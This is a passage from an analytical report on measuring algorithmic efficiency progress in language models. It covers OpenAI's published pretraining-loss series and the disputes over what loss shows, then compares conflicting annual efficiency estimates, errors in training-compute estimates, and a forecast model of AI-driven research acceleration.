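Prices are most useful for checking claims about practical progress. Reaching a fixed score became much cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the average price of running a benchmark rose for GPQA Diamond and stayed roughly flat for SWE-bench Verified, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

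### OpenAI's loss series

Loss reflects the effect of training compute much more closely. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. All the measurements use the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training.

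GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. On average, predicting a token was like choosing among 2.7 equally likely options for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the later model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

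The slower rate averages two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by about 0.08, roughly as much as the first line implies for the whole period from 2022 to early 2026. After that it hardly moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Even so, GPT-5.5 only matched the loss of GPT-4.5.

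gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that this history explains the acceleration. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing capacity it had not yet used. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. It fits the long plateau well. If it is right, the sevenfold change reflects one company catching up, and part of it comes from larger training runs rather than better methods.

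Pretraining loss alone cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The series shows how good each model was after pretraining without any estimate of compute, but a CEG also depends on the compute used, which OpenAI has not published. Anthropic has disclosed slightly more. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is evidence that better methods were the main cause of Anthropic's recent progress, but an upper limit on compute is not enough to calculate a gain.

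### What a fall in loss is worth

Even the compute that an older method would have needed is hard to get from OpenAI's series. Suppose the older method's loss falls towards a floor $E$ as $C^{-\gamma}$. Moving from loss $L_1$ to $L_2$ then multiplies the compute it needs by

$$\frac{C_2^*}{C_1^*} = \left(\frac{L_1-E}{L_2-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, and it matters a lot here. The table assumes $\gamma = 0.1$, close to the 0.093 that controlled runs gave for small transformers. The floor must lie below about 0.7, since Pachocki expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

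| Assumed floor $E$ | Compute multiple, loss from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute multiple, loss from 0.904 to 0.902 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 745 | 1.07 |

A fit to real training runs would pair a higher floor with a larger exponent, so the true uncertainty in the middle column is smaller than it looks. Still, the progress from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 could plausibly be equivalent to a tenfold or a hundredfold increase in compute. The values in the last column, which covers the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3, are small whatever the floor, even though the two models have very different benchmark scores.

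### Gains that loss does not register

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, made this mismatch the centre of his reply to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal and oaoage both report the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
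| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had reasoning training, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the index rises as loss falls. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 would raise the index by 0.7 points. The index actually rose by 22 points, so loss accounts for about 3% of the rise.

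The contrast is just as clear in units of compute. If the index rises by 8 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, as it did within two Llama families, a 22-point gain is equivalent to using between 29 and 560 times as much compute. Measured by loss, the same improvement is equivalent to at most 1.07 times as much. The index-based estimates are uncertain because they extend slopes from older models to a reasoning model, and some of the 22 points come from longer answers, but no reasonable choice of slope would make the two measures agree.

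Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores ten points higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly the same loss. At the Llama slopes, that gain is equivalent to using 5 to 18 times as much compute.

Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capabilities but not its maximum. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly raise a model's scores without changing the measured loss.

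Letting a model reason in writing would not lower its loss either, as Pachocki acknowledges. Loss and benchmark results can conflict even without later training, as they did for the diffusion models that Wang and colleagues trained.

### The case for loss, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Pachocki accepts that loss misses advances made after pretraining, but he argues that the underlying ability comes from prediction. A model that predicts text better can also compress it further, and he thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence that this training creates. Loss also has the practical advantages of changing smoothly and not saturating as a test with a maximum score does.

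The record since 2023 supports both sides. For almost three years the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while their benchmark scores rose enormously, so anyone relying on loss would have missed most of the progress. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, and the models became able to do much harder mathematics. Those models also had more reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much the better pretraining contributed. A stronger base model may also learn more from the same reinforcement learning. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

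His other objection about measurement is that developers could adjust training to make the loss look worse while leaving the model just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on any text that includes one.

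An ordinary change such as a new tokenizer can also distort the figures. A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and when it produces fewer of them, each contains more information. If a new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is far larger than the one recorded between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between those two models, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series may not correct for it. If it doesn't, GPT-4o improved more than its loss suggests, and some of the long plateau is an artefact.

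Larsen and colleagues point out that it becomes unclear how to compare losses if a developer stops training models solely on next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues had this problem with their diffusion models, whose compute multiple changed with the scoring rule.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Because the test text is all code, better training data for programming would lower this loss more than the loss on other text, and in that respect the series resembles a single benchmark.

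Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Faisal reports that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not the loss values themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading developers. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens would remove the problem of companies using different tokenizers.

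## How far the estimates disagree, and why

The estimates so far are given as cumulative gains, halving times or yearly rates, so comparing them requires a common unit. The annual efficiency factor works best because most studies report it or give enough information to calculate it. Central estimates of this factor for language models range from 1.7 to about 60, and they depend more on the choice of method than on the choice of benchmark.

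### Converting the estimates

The regression by Mertens and colleagues compares two periods whose midpoints are the start of April 2023 and the middle of November 2024, or 1.625 years apart. Their two gains convert as follows:

$$7.5^{1/1.625} = 3.5 \ \text{(MMLU-Pro)}, \qquad 11^{1/1.625} = 4.4 \ \text{(MATH Level 5)}$$

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their controlled runs to the compute of leading models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.2-fold per year ($6{,}930^{1/11}$).

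The 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a normalised MMLU-Pro score of 15% is harder to convert to an annual rate, because the result depends on the end date chosen. The first model passed that score in January 2023 and the data end in March 2025, which gives a fall of about 6-fold a year. But Nvidia released the last model in the series, Minitron 4B, in the summer of 2024, and ending the period there gives about 14-fold a year. With small developers included, the fall is 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year over the longer period.

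The table leaves out one-off gains from a technique, such as the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models, because turning them into a rate would require knowing how often such techniques appear. The table also leaves out prices, which reflect the cost of running a model.

The last row uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that this horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, and attribute to better methods the part of its growth that increased training compute doesn't explain.

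| Benchmark or index | Method | Period | Annual factor | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Retraining old and new designs | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – | Hernandez and Brown |
| ImageNet | Regression | About 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Loss on three bodies of text | Regression | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 | Ho and colleagues |
| Loss on web text | Controlled runs, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.2 | – | Gundlach and colleagues |
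| CORE | One pair, with a guess at hardware's share | 2019–2026 | 1.7 | – | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* |
| MMLU | One pair and a fitted curve | 2020–2025 | 2 to 5 | – | Epoch AI |
| MMLU-Pro | Regression | 2023–2024 | 3.5 | 2.7 to 5.2 | Mertens and colleagues |
| MATH Level 5 | Regression | 2023–2024 | 4.4 | – | Mertens and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro at 15% | Least compute, major developers | 2023–2025 | 6 to 14 | – | Mertens and colleagues |
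| MMLU-Pro at 15% | Least compute, all developers | 2023–2025 | About 60 | – | Mertens and colleagues |
| Artificial Analysis index | Least compute, median threshold | 2023–2025 | 16 | 2.1 to 30,000 | MIRI |
| Epoch's capability index | Slopes within model families | To 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| Epoch's capability index | Least compute, median threshold | To 2025 | 10 | 2 to 400 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
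| Epoch's capability index | Regression on compute and date | To 2025 | 20 | 7 to 40 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| METR time horizon | Statistical model | To 2025 | 3.6 | 2 to 37 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker |

The intervals are of different kinds. Those for the two least-compute medians give the spread across thresholds, and the one for MMLU-Pro covers only a change of one standard error in the slope. The others are 95% intervals, though the one for slopes within families combines the intervals of three families. The upper end of 8 for the ImageNet regression is based on a halving time rounded to 4 months, and the more precise 3.6 months gives 10.

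### Changing the benchmark and changing the method

Only one study in the table applies the same method to two benchmarks. Its annual factor is 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 on MATH Level 5, which is about a quarter higher.

On MMLU-Pro, switching from the regression to the least-compute method raises the factor from 3.5 to at least 6 among major developers and to about 60 among all developers. The underlying gains, which don't depend on uncertain dates, also differ more by method than by benchmark. Changing the benchmark raises the gain from 7.5 to 11, while changing the method raises it from 7.5 to 50 among major developers and to 8,000 among all developers. On a logarithmic scale, the increases from changing the method are about five and 18 times as large as the increase from changing the benchmark.

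Three methods applied to the same capability index also gave different estimates, of 6, 10 and 20 times a year. On ImageNet, the estimates from retraining and regression differ by a factor of only 1.5, and part of that difference may come from the different periods they cover.

So the method matters more than the choice of benchmark in these data, but the evidence about benchmarks is limited to one pair of tests. Both use exam-style questions and were run on largely the same models. There is no comparable pair for coding or for long tasks. The indices can't show differences between benchmarks, because each reduces a model to one score before the calculation begins.

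One-off gains vary much more between benchmarks than the two annual factors from the regression on hundreds of models. For Minerva, direct comparisons of model sizes put the gain below 9 on some tests and above 67 on others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. The regression's two factors may be close because it averages over many techniques, some of which help mainly in mathematics and others mainly elsewhere, but nobody has tested this explanation.

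### Similar numbers for different quantities

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of language-modelling loss, compiled many of these estimates for Epoch AI. Their error bars together ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including training after pretraining, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho said this guess might change from one day to the next.

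An efficiency gain of 10 times a year would compound to about a million-fold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though Ho considers their designs fairly similar. Over six years, the low end of the interval implies a 64-fold gain and the high end a 16-billion-fold gain. Ho suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the measured progress, but isn't sure that they fully account for it.

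When researchers recalculated the 2024 study's interval with updated data, it widened from between 1.8 and 6.3 a year to between 1.5 and 64. Almost no estimates cover the training that follows pretraining. The main annual figure Ho knew of was 3, an informal estimate in Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for it.

Ho still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, partly because different approaches all suggest fast progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes that kind of inference. It argues that three well-known halving times that look like independent confirmation (8, 6 and 7½ months) each describe something else.

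The 8-month figure is Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining. The post argues that this rate mostly reflects two old changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, becoming more beneficial as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled runs support this, although that evidence relies on a long extrapolation.

The 6-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The post suggests that his estimate may count some progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the added communication between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could record a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but an outsider who counts operations would see only a larger training run. Multiplying the recorded improvement by the growth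 in operations would count the same progress twice. This is a guess about what Amodei meant, by an author who admits to having no experience of training language models.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 7½-month figure from prices, so it concerns the cost of running models. The post attributes it mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and so improve as those do. That explanation is plausible but untested.

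In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI draws the opposite conclusion from two of the same figures. Tadepalli notes that the price-based rate is close to the pretraining rate and concludes that the two kinds of measurement agree. However, one figure does little to confirm the other, because a developer can make a model much cheaper to run without reducing its training compute.

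### What moves the numbers

The largest differences in the table come from the choice of score level. MIRI's annual factors run from 2.1 at 50 points to 30,000 at 45, but the factors at the neighbouring thresholds of 30, 35 and 40 points are 17, 26 and 17 (reported as slopes of 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22 powers of ten a year). The extreme values come from series that cover short periods, which explains part of the apparent effect of score level.

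The estimates also varied greatly with score level on ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving times convert to annual factors of 2.9 at 60% accuracy and about 250,000 at 88%.

The choice of developers affects the estimates nearly as much. In the MMLU-Pro regression, keeping only the major developers cuts the gain from 7.5 to 2.2 (from 3.5 to 1.6 per year). In the least-compute series, adding the small developers makes the fall in compute 160 times as large.

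Mertens and colleagues also divided the variation in MMLU-Pro scores among its possible sources. Depending on the sample, shared progress over time made up 3% to 10% of the variation, differences between developers made up 14% to 34%, and differences between individual models that the regression could not explain made up 32% to 47%. The trend researchers want to measure is small compared with the differences among models released at the same time, so adding or removing a group of developers can easily change the estimate.

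The estimates also differ because they use different slopes. On the capability index, a slope fitted to all models gives a rate of 2.7 a year, while the slope of the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20, with little else changed. The selection bias that Whitfill describes affects the estimates through the slope too, and a rough correction for it would reduce the rate for language-modelling loss from 2.7 to 1.1 a year.

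The choice of baseline can have an even larger effect on a cumulative gain. Changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of about 2,700 in the 6,930-fold gain from Gundlach and colleagues' controlled runs. Measuring only the scale-independent remainder would give a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or 1.09-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. For distilled models, counting the larger model's training compute can reverse the result, as it did for Minitron 4B.

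Leaked test questions and deliberate training for benchmarks raise newer models' scores, which inflates estimates of progress by an amount nobody has measured well. Differences in test settings can raise or lower the estimates. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that even the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index come from varying evaluation set-ups.

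### Errors in training compute

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) gives some idea of how large the error is. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the compute of leading models, had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov considered a figure about a quarter of that.

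Nesov's revision also shows how such an error can arise. Outsiders often estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. Chips of that generation perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about number format doubles or halves the estimate. Nesov now thinks Anthropic may have used the 16-bit format and half as many chips as previously assumed, which together give the factor of four.

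The effect on a compute-equivalent gain depends on which models the error affects. Suppose that outsiders overestimate the new model's compute by a factor $e_{\text{new}}$ and the compute of every model on the baseline curve by $e_{\text{base}}$. The curve then moves to the right by $\log_{10} e_{\text{base}}$, and the reported gain is

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{reported}} = \text{CEG}_{\text{true}} \times \frac{e_{\text{base}}}{e_{\text{new}}}$$

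The table applies a threefold overestimate to a true gain of 9 between models released two years apart.

| Compute overestimated threefold | Reported CEG | Reported annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 3.0 |
| New model only | 3 | 1.7 |
| Baseline only | 27 | 5.2 |
| Both | 9 | 3.0 |

The same mistake changes the annual factor by $3^{1/t}$, where $t$ is the number of years between the models, so it matters more over a short period. The change is a factor of 1.25 when the models are five years apart and more than 500,000 when they are one month apart.

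The errors in the last row cancel only if they are the same for every model on the baseline curve. If outsiders estimate small models correctly and overestimate large ones, the curve also becomes too shallow. Suppose a family's compute actually spans a factor of 100, and the error grows steadily from zero for the smallest model to threefold for the largest. The family then appears to span a factor of 300, which stretches every logarithmic distance by $\log 300 / \log 100$, or 1.24. If a new model has the same true compute and the same threefold error as the family's largest member, a true gain of 9 appears as $9^{1.24}$, or about 15.

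When researchers compare a recent Claude model with older open models, whose compute is fairly well known, the second row of the table applies and measured progress is too slow. But overestimating Claude's compute can also make progress look too fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the start of the series at MIRI's 45-point threshold, so a lower compute estimate for it would probably make the fitted line fall less steeply.

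### What the disagreement costs

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) shows how much these disagreements matter for forecasting whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed computing hardware. In its model, this requires AI both to increase its share of research tasks fast enough and to become efficient enough at the tasks it already does.

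The efficiency condition holds if efficiency improves faster than research effort grows. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which rose by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The paper's central estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the condition barely holds.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the model's six inputs from ranges based on published evidence, and the acceleration occurred in 49% of them. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome. Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency combines with them. The acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

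The forecast needs efficiency in running models, for which the evidence is scarce, so Tadepalli also uses estimates of training efficiency:

| Estimate | Annual factor | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open models, less hardware | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining loss | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Computer vision | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Controlled runs, scale-independent part only | 1.09 | 0.09 | 1/6 |

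Even the price estimate, which comes closest to measuring the right quantity, has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 a year, which easily includes the threshold of 2.4. The weights are also a matter of judgement. With equal weights, the average logarithm falls from 0.92 to 0.79, equivalent to a factor of 2.2 a year, and the central estimate no longer meets the condition.
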